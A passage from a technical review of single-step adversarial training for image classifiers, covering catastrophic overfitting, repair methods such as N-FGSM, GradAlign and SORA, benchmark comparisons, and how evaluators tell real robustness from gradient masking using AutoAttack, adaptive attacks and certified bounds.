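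Clipping is harmful here because it cancels much of the gradient step. Suppose the budget is 8 and the noise raises a pixel by 14. A signed step of 8 then leaves the pixel at +22 or +6, depending on the gradient. Clipping changes these to +8 and +6, so the two outcomes differ by 2 instead of 16. The clipped perturbation is mostly noise, and noise alone gives a network little robustness.

N-FGSM is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start helps only by making perturbations shorter. If the noise is unrelated to the gradient's signs, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

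$$\sqrt{\tfrac{k^2}{3} + \alpha^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac{4}{3} + 1} \approx 1.53\,\varepsilon .$$

The training perturbations in de Jorge and colleagues' method are typically more than 1.5 times as large as those in plain FGSM, which collapses, and well above the 0.89ε of Wong and colleagues' method. Avoiding collapse seems to depend on the ratio of noise to step size. With noise of size k = ε and a step of 1.25ε, a CIFAR-10 network reached 49.68% accuracy under PGD, but lengthening the step to 1.5ε with the same noise reduced accuracy to zero. Nobody has a full explanation, but de Jorge and colleagues found that strong noise kept the loss surface smooth, much as an explicit penalty on curvature does.

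N-FGSM avoided collapse at every budget tested on CIFAR-10, up to 16/255, though not always with the default settings. A wider network needed noise of 4ε at 16/255, and the largest budgets on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, required changes to the noise or the step size. N-FGSM's accuracy under PGD also fell further behind that of ten-step PGD training as the budget grew.

On ImageNet at 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues measured PGD accuracy of 17.12% for N-FGSM, 16.49% for random-start FGSM and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had instead found that random-start FGSM collapsed at that budget and plain FGSM did not. Each group seems to have relied on very few runs, so 6/255 is probably close to the budget at which both FGSM variants start to fail, with chance or small differences in set-up deciding which one does.

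### Penalties on curvature

Another approach is to train the network to keep its loss close to linear, as FGSM assumes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this with GradAlign, which adds a penalty for poor gradient alignment to the FGSM loss:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big].$$

Here η is a random point within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.1) at the image and (0.3, 0.1) at the random point, the cosine is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.2λ. Doubling both gradients leaves the penalty unchanged, so it discourages the gradient from changing direction but not from being large. Large gradients do not harm FGSM when the loss is linear, because FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient.

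GradAlign prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget up to 16/255, and in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255. It also prevented collapse over 200 epochs of training. The penalty measures the gradient only at random points, so in principle a network could keep those gradients aligned while its loss still curves in the FGSM direction. These results suggest that networks don't readily learn to do this.

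GradAlign's main weakness is that it is slow. Lowering its penalty requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to the parameters, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM. In the benchmark, GradAlign took 94 minutes on CIFAR-10, not far short of the 117 minutes for PGD training with averaged weights. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, it took ten hours, two hours longer than PGD training, and was less robust (17.87% under AutoAttack against 19.77%), which leaves no reason to use the single-step method there.

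GradAlign can also be hard to tune. De Jorge and colleagues had to change λ for each budget, and for a wide network on SVHN they found no value that worked at 6/255 or above. Some or all of the runs produced a network that gave nearly the same answer for every image.

Later penalties are faster to compute but have been less reliable. ELLE, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024, also encourages the loss to stay locally linear, and in the benchmark it took about half as long as GradAlign on CIFAR-10. Its average accuracy under AutoAttack was 32.46%, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which is consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under 50-step PGD the average was 47.19%, so the failed run must have scored much higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

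Other methods penalise differences between the network's outputs on related inputs, which avoids differentiating a gradient. One of these, NuAT, was the most robust fast method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10, with 50.10% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, it was the least robust of all 21 methods, with 14.41%. A developer who chose NuAT for CIFAR-100 because of its CIFAR-10 result would have been badly misled, although Pan and Yao write that the rankings were broadly the same across datasets.

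### Adjusting the step to the curvature

A developer can also shorten the step when the loss bends, instead of keeping the loss straight. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the right length with almost no extra computation. Every single-step method computes the input gradient g at the starting point. To update the weights, it then runs backpropagation on the adversarial example, and extending that pass by one layer gives the input gradient g′ there. Comparing the two gradients shows how much the loss bends along the step.

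Let p be the signs of g. The slope of the loss along the attack direction is $\|g\|_1$ at the start and p·g′ at the end. If the slope falls steadily over a step of length a, it reaches zero, and the loss reaches its peak, at a distance of

$$\frac{a}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

For example, if a step of 5/255 halves the slope, r is 0.5 and the peak lies at 10/255. If the slope has turned negative, the step has gone past the peak, and the formula gives a shorter step.

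SORA simplifies this. It replaces a with a fixed value of 0.02 (about 5/255), averages r over recent batches and caps the result at 2ε. In the next batch, each pixel takes a random step between zero and this length. The limit for each batch is therefore estimated from different images and slightly older weights. Teymourian and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because a collapse affects nearly all images at once.

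The cosine between the same two gradients, which the paper calls PertAlign, can also serve as an early warning. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Gradient alignment fell at the same time, but measuring it takes an extra gradient computation.

The advantage of an adjustable step shows up on harder datasets. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while N-FGSM reached only 1.90%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%. Teymourian and colleagues used one configuration per method throughout, so N-FGSM might have done better on PathMNIST with different settings. They say they searched for settings that would make the older methods work there, but found none that did so without greatly reducing robustness on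 datasets such as CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the longest permitted step for almost all of training, so this dataset barely tests the benefit of adjusting the step length. On PathMNIST, the length kept changing. Removing the adjustment there cut accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, but removing the random variation between pixels cut it only to 45.35%. The small effect of removing that variation gives little support to Teymourian and colleagues' explanation that collapse comes partly from a lack of variety in the perturbations.

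### Resetting to averaged weights

Pan lets the collapse begin and then undoes it by switching to the averaged weights, which stayed robust when the current ones collapsed. After each epoch, the software measures the accuracy of the current weights under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value so far, the software replaces the current weights with the average. It then waits at least three epochs before another reset and makes no more than five resets in a run.

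Pan chose a threshold of 8 points because accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points in 600 epochs of healthy training, but dropped by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of every collapse. If the threshold is too high, the reset can come too late to help. In one run, a threshold of 8 triggered a reset at the first bad epoch, and the network finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came later, when the average it restored had already started to go bad, and the network finished with 7.94%. Thresholds of 3 and 5 did almost no harm, so it is safer to set the value too low than too high.

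The rule doesn't fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually collapses there too. Pan therefore combined the rule with a stronger method that starts from random noise, takes one signed step, and adds two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images. The penalties require a third forward pass per batch, and a training run takes 63 minutes.

This combination reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, slightly above the 26.90% for PGD, with about half the computation. These are the best results so far for single-step training under the benchmark's protocol.

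The reset rule explains only part of these results. It never triggered on CIFAR-100, so the 27.15% there came from the penalties alone. Pan also had to retune those penalties, because the strength that worked on CIFAR-10 gave 11.2% on CIFAR-100. The published results include AutoAttack scores for more than a dozen other settings. If Pan used those scores to choose the final setting, that choice could explain some of the quarter-point lead over PGD.

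On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the rule and none did with it, but the rule triggered a reset in only one of the four. The other run that had collapsed without the rule finished at 50.40% with no reset, so something else must have prevented its collapse. Pan notes that even adding measurements to a run can change the random numbers it uses, which can change which runs collapse. Four runs without a collapse are also statistically compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

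The rule also depends on PGD detecting the problem. In one of the unprotected runs, the rule would never have triggered a reset, because the model kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD on the held-out images until the end of training. Yet its accuracy on test images was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack.

### Better attacks instead of the missing derivative

Of these methods, only Fast-BAT accounts for how the attack changes with the model's parameters when computing the training gradient. N-FGSM and Pan's method take signed steps, so their implicit gradient is zero, as in plain FGSM. SORA's step length does depend on the network, but the training update treats it as a constant.

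GradAlign comes closest to including a term for the adversary's response, because it differentiates the input gradient with respect to the parameters, and such a term would need the same second derivatives. But GradAlign uses them to make the loss more linear, which brings the single step closer to the true maximum, where the adversary's response no longer matters. Strong noise and adjustable steps serve the same purpose with less computation.

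These repairs make a collapse less likely but don't rule it out, so early stopping and Pan's reset use PGD as an outside check. With ten-step PGD on 1,000 images, this check takes about 10,000 gradient computations, roughly a tenth of what an epoch of FGSM training takes on the other 49,000.

### Single-step against multi-step training

The table groups results by experiment. Pan followed the benchmark's protocol, so the CIFAR-10 rows from Pan and the benchmark can be compared. The other experiments differ in data, attack or training schedule, so their rows can be compared only within the same experiment and dataset.

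| Experiment | Training method | Dataset and network | Budget | Attack | Accuracy | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues | Single-step | ImageNet, Inception v3 | 16/256 | Worst of 20 transfer attacks | 59.2% | 187 epochs |
| | Ensemble, two fixed networks | Same | 16/256 | Same | 66.0% | 280 epochs |
| Wong and colleagues | Random-start FGSM | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 50-step PGD | 46.06% | 12 min |
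| | Seven-step PGD | Same | 8/255 | Same | 50.69% | 69 min |
| Pan and Yao | Random-start FGSM | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 43.09% | 32 min |
| | N-FGSM | Same | 8/255 | Same | 47.77% | 32 min |
| | GradAlign | Same | 8/255 | Same | 47.99% | 94 min |
| | ELLE | Same | 8/255 | Same | 32.46% | 49 min |
| | LIET | Same | 8/255 | Same | 49.99% | 43 min |
| | PGD, averaged weights | Same | 8/255 | Same | 50.49% | 117 min |
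| Pan | Penalties and reset rule | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 50.45% | 63 min |
| | Penalties and reset rule | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 27.15% | 63 min |
| Teymourian and colleagues | N-FGSM | PathMNIST, PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | 1.90% | Similar to FGSM |
| | SORA | Same | 8/255 | Same | 35.54% | Similar to FGSM |

LIET, which Pan and three colleagues proposed in 2025, removes label information during training. It is the most consistent method in the benchmark. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it came within half a percentage point of PGD training with averaged weights. On Tiny-ImageNet the two were about level, with LIET at 19.88% and PGD training at 19.77%.

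Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on which version of PGD training is the reference. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods did at least as well as PGD training without averaged weights, which scored 44.33%. None beat PGD training with averaged weights. The second comparison is the fair one because the fast methods all used averaged weights, and it shows that they nearly match PGD training with much less computation.

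Averaging the weights also makes the fast methods look more stable than they are. Plain FGSM training scored 37.28% in the benchmark instead of falling to zero, because averaged weights stay robust for longer and Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images. A developer who keeps the final weights should not expect the benchmark's figures.

The near parity is also specific to a budget of 8/255. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM and GradAlign avoid collapse, but they produce less robust models than ten-step PGD training does.

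## How can an evaluator tell robustness from gradient masking?

A robust model and one with masked gradients can get the same score under FGSM, so an evaluator has to try other attacks to tell them apart. Attacks that take many steps, use another network's gradients, or use no gradients tend to fail for different reasons. If none of them does much more damage than the others, the model is probably about as robust as it looks.

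A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Accuracy under FGSM or any other attack is an upper bound on this share, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists.

Gomes found in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) that this bound can be useless. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. SPSA is a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope of the loss by comparing loss values at random nearby points.

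| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| FGSM, no collapse | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 26.0% |
| FGSM, collapsed | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The figures look like results for 100 or 200 images, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the large gaps are clear. An evaluator who used only FGSM would have ranked the collapsed network far above the PGD-trained one, but the other three attacks reverse that order.

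The last row, a published defence, is more troubling because its accuracy is about 73% under both PGD and SPSA but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. Similar results from one gradient attack and one gradient-free attack are therefore not enough to show that a model is robust.

Gomes also looked for measures of masking that need less computation. One of the best was the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which was 0.72 for the PGD-trained network and 0.07 for the collapsed one, but also 0.06 for the network with ordinary training. A low value means that a single step is a poor guide to the loss, which can happen without any defence.

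### Signs of gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five signs that a gradient-based attack is not working properly:

- A single-step attack causes more errors than a multi-step one. The multi-step attack has more chances to improve its perturbation, so it has probably got stuck at a local peak.
- A transfer or gradient-free attack causes more errors than a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything that these attackers can, so the target's gradients must be misleading.
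- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more points.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images. Such an attacker could replace the image entirely, so any failure is the attack's fault.
- A larger budget doesn't cause more errors, as happened with Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network.

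Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not identify every case of gradient masking. For instance, single-step attacks aren't stronger than multi-step ones against a collapsed FGSM-trained network. PGD damages it far more than FGSM does, as a multi-step attack should.

Gomes therefore proposed another sign of gradient masking, a large gap between a reasonable single-step attack and stronger ones. The gap between FGSM and PGD is 5.5 points for the PGD-trained network and 73 points for the collapsed one.

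Increasing the test budget also gives mixed results. Gomes trained a network with FGSM at 16/255, and its accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% at a test budget of 8/255 to 88.5% at 16/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so this network fails the check. But the collapsed network in the table would have passed, because its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 57.5%.

### Seven of nine defences

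Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR whose designers claimed robustness to white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the kind of gradient masking that a defence's design causes. New attacks within the original perturbation budgets broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the robustness claimed for the other two, PGD training and the cascade training of Na and colleagues.

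One of the broken defences, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off units in the network. Its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. One gradient reflects only one random choice of units, so Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each one. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

Another defence, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, a step that has no useful derivative. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy under its designers' own white-box attack. But their results already showed a sign of masking, because perturbations transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy further, to 67%.

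Athalye and colleagues ran the network as usual but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding. They concluded that the network had trained against a weak attack and could not withstand a stronger one. The training attack took seven steps, so a multi-step training attack isn't necessarily strong.

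### Attacks on the one-parameter loss

The loss from the earlier one-parameter example shows how different attacks can disagree about the same model. With a = 0.1, a value that FGSM training passes through on its way to zero, the loss is

$$L(\delta) = 1 + 0.1\,\delta - 0.6\,\delta^3, \qquad -1 \le \delta \le 1 .$$

It has a small peak at δ = 0.24 and its true maximum at δ = −1. The lowest point between them is at δ = −0.24.

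| Attack | Final δ | Loss found |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.50 |
| Small steps from the clean input | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Small steps from a random start above −0.24 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| Small steps from a random start below −0.24 | −1 | 1.50 |

With a budget of 1, FGSM halves the loss instead of raising it. Reducing the budget to 0.24 would reveal the problem, because FGSM would then produce a loss of 1.02.

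An attack that takes small steps from the clean input does better than the fast gradient sign method, but it stops at a local peak in the loss that isn't the highest. Doubling the number of steps changes nothing, because the attack has already converged. Checking for convergence is useful, but it doesn't show that the attack has found the highest loss.

A random start succeeds if it falls below −0.24. That part of the range has a length of 0.76 out of 2, so a uniform random start succeeds about 38% of the time. The probability that ten independent starts all fail is 0.62¹⁰, or about 0.8%.

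Random starts can work much less well on real images. If only 1% of starting points led to an adversarial example, ten random starts would all fail about 90% of the time. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that at least ten random starts have worked well in practice. This is useful advice, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack will find an adversarial example when one exists.

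Random sampling, which uses no gradients, also works well here because 5% of points lie below −0.9, where the loss is above 1.34. It becomes much less effective in higher dimensions. If an attack needed ten coordinates to fall in such a range at once, about one sample in ten trillion would succeed. Random search is therefore a good way to expose masking when adversarial examples are common, but its failure is weak evidence of robustness.

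### What each part of AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because evaluators often chose poor settings for PGD (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as an error if any of them fools the model.

Two of the four attacks use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range. At set points, it checks whether at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss. If not, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point found so far.

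On the one-parameter loss, APGD starts at the clean input and moves to δ = 1. It then moves to −0.25, because it carries over part of the previous move, and the next step takes it to −1, the true maximum. This works only because −0.25 is just past the loss's low point at −0.24.

The two APGD attacks differ in the loss they try to raise. The first uses cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers. Write $z_i$ for the model's score for class i and $p_i$ for the probability it computes from the scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

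$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

If the model is so confident that the probabilities of all the wrong classes round to 0, every term becomes 0, as happened with the ballot classifiers. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the scores by a large number, which doesn't change any predictions.

The second APGD attack avoids this with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, whose basic form is

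$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 100, 40 and 10, with the first class correct, the DLR loss is −60/90, or about −0.67. Dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients, but it searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image and keeps those that bring the model closer to a wrong answer, using up to 5,000 queries.

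The table gives some of Croce and Hein's results for CIFAR-10, with budgets of about 8/255. Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al. proposed the defences in the last three rows.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Random-start FGSM (Wong and colleagues) | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
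| Pang and colleagues' defence | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Chan and colleagues' defence | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao and colleagues' defence | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

For the two adversarially trained networks, the results of the three gradient attacks are within three points of each other, and the gradient-free Square Attack does less damage, as expected if the gradients are useful. For each of the other defences, at least one attack fails badly where another succeeds. Square Attack does the most damage on Xiao and colleagues' network, which is a clear sign of masking. Their design keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes the output jump when the input changes slightly.

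Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 models without random components. All but one were less accurate than published, 13 of them by more than ten points. They recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as still the standard tool behind RobustBench, a public benchmark of robust models.

### Stronger tests that failed

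A weak multi-step attack can be as misleading as FGSM. After one of the collapses that Pan studied, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD showed that the network had lost its robustness. The three-step attack moved each pixel by 2/255 per step, so it could move at most 6/255 from its starting point, although the budget was 8/255. Such an attack is little better than FGSM on a network that has learned to resist steps near the image.

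Evaluating with 50-step PGD can also overestimate robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a single-step training method whose CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack.

Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020) similarly found in *SOAR* that a penalty based on the curvature of the loss greatly improved robustness to PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but their own tests with AutoAttack showed that the networks were vulnerable.

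Gradient-free attacks can also fail against a model that isn't robust, because some rely on its output probabilities. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* rescaled the outputs of an ordinary film-review classifier to make it extremely confident. Accuracy under a word-substitution attack rose from 20.4% to 59.3%, although every prediction on unaltered text stayed the same. The attack uses changes in the model's probabilities to choose words, and after the rescaling those probabilities barely moved. As with the DDi model, an evaluator can undo most of the effect by rescaling the outputs.

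A gradient-free attack may also be too weak to reveal masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares SPSA with PGD on several kinds of model and takes SPSA's lower success as confirmation that all but one of them are free of masking. For most models, however, SPSA used only 16 samples to estimate each gradient, on images with 784 pixels. SPSA beat PGD in one case, which is good evidence of masking there, but its lower success in the other cases is much weaker evidence that masking is absent.

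AutoAttack can also fail. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small image-denoising network in front of an existing classifier. They kept the classifier fixed and trained the denoiser on PGD examples for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of around one millionth. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts then lowered accuracy by only a few points, even though the combined network was fully differentiable.

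Square Attack was partly effective against these models, so Boytsov and colleagues combined three of the models and selected one at random for each query. This hinders an attack that keeps any change to the input that raises the loss, since the loss may have changed only because a different model was used. AutoAttack's version for randomised models leaves out Square Attack and relies entirely on gradients.

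With an adversarially trained classifier behind the denoisers, the ensemble had 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An attack designed for this defence cut that to 18.2%. With ordinary classifiers, the ensembles' accuracy was near zero under such attacks, despite AutoAttack scores near the best then known. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but other evaluators may not notice the warning that AutoAttack prints when it detects one.

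### Adaptive evaluation

An attacker designs an adaptive attack after learning exactly how a defence works. The attack may bypass a component of the defence, use a different loss or average over the defence's random choices. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks of very limited value, because existing attacks were designed for older defences.

An adaptive attack can still be too weak to expose a defence's flaws. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke or weakened thirteen published defences, almost all of which had already been tested adaptively by their designers. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own and mostly amounted to gradient descent on a better loss. Designers had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that broke an earlier defence. No single strategy worked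 on all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive evaluation can't be fully automated.

Some of the diagnosis can be automated. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) developed six indicators that detect when an attack's optimisation has gone wrong, along with a procedure for fixing it. They tested the indicators on more than 15 models in three application areas.

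An evaluator can check whether an attack is getting any information from a defence's gradient by replacing that gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) tried this on a defence that compresses and reconstructs images before classifying them, and the attack worked about as well as before. The real gradient had evidently been no more useful than noise, so the paper attributed the defence's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

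Recent research has also found these problems outside single-step training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review with an automated testing tool, describes evidence that TRADES, a popular form of multi-step adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings. It also reports cases where software computed incorrect gradients for defences that use a diffusion model to clean images. The review finds no single procedure that covers ordinary models, randomised models, and systems that handle several kinds of data or act as agents.

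An adversarially trained network with a standard architecture and no randomness is easier to evaluate, because it has no special component to bypass. Adapting the attack mostly means choosing the loss, step size, number of steps and starting points carefully. AutoAttack already does much of this, so its result on such a network is more trustworthy than its result on an unusual defence, though it still doesn't prove that the network is robust.

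### Certified bounds

A certified bound, unlike any attack, can prove that a model has no adversarial example within the budget around a particular image. The one-parameter loss shows the idea. Its slope is never steeper than 1.7 within the permitted range. Suppose an evaluator computes the loss at 201 points, spaced 0.01 apart. No δ is more than 0.005 from one of them, so the loss anywhere is at most

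$$1.5 + 1.7 \times 0.005 = 1.5085 .$$

An attack that reaches −1 shows that the maximum is at least 1.5. The true maximum therefore lies between 1.5 and 1.5085, so even a better attack cannot exceed 1.5085.

This method is impractical for images, since two coordinates would need 40,401 points and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. Many verifiers instead compute the range of values each layer can produce, given the ranges from the layer before. These ranges can be too wide. Suppose two units both output 1 + x, where x lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the model is correct whenever the first output minus the second, plus 0.1, is positive. That quantity is always 0.1, so the model is always correct, but a verifier that treats the two ranges separately computes a minimum of 0.9 − 1.1 + 0.1 = −0.1 and cannot certify it.

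A failed certificate is no evidence of an adversarial example, just as a failed attack is no evidence of robustness. Certification gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound. Croce and Hein describe an MNIST network whose designers proved that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32% at a perturbation budget of 0.3. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96% at the same budget, so only 64 of the 10,000 test digits were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

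Such close bounds are rare. Carlini and colleagues note that verification often takes too much computation even for modestly sized networks, and that most methods work only on networks designed for them. As of 2019, the best defences without proofs appeared far more robust than the certified ones. A certificate also covers only the images that the evaluator checked and the type of perturbation in the proof, so it doesn't rule out adversarial examples around other images or those made by other changes, such as rotations.

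### An order of checks for an adversarially trained model

An evaluator should first fix the budget and assume that the attacker knows the whole model. The checks below are ordered from least to most demanding, and after each one the evaluator should count an image as an error if any attack so far has made the model misclassify it. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy depends heavily on attack settings and implementation, so the evaluator should report those with the result.

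| Check | If the model does badly | If the model does well |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from at least ten random starts, with enough steps that doubling them changes little | Accuracy far below the FGSM score shows that the FGSM score was false. | One may report accuracy under this PGD attack, as an upper bound. |
| The same attack at budgets from zero up to half the pixel range | If accuracy rises with the budget, or stays above guessing at the end, the attack is faulty and needs repair. | The attack behaves consistently, which says nothing yet about robustness. |
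| Transfer, gradient-free and random-search attacks, compared with PGD image by image | If they fool the model on many images where PGD failed, its gradients are probably masked. | One may say that these attacks found no sign of masking. |
| AutoAttack | A large fall below the PGD score shows that PGD missed many adversarial examples. | One may report the AutoAttack score and compare it with others at the same budget. |
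| An attack designed for this particular model, especially if it has random or unusual components | The lower score replaces the AutoAttack score. | One may say that the model withstood a serious attempt to break it, and describe the attempt. |
| Certification, where it is feasible | Nothing follows for images without a certificate. | One may claim that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer on the certified images. |
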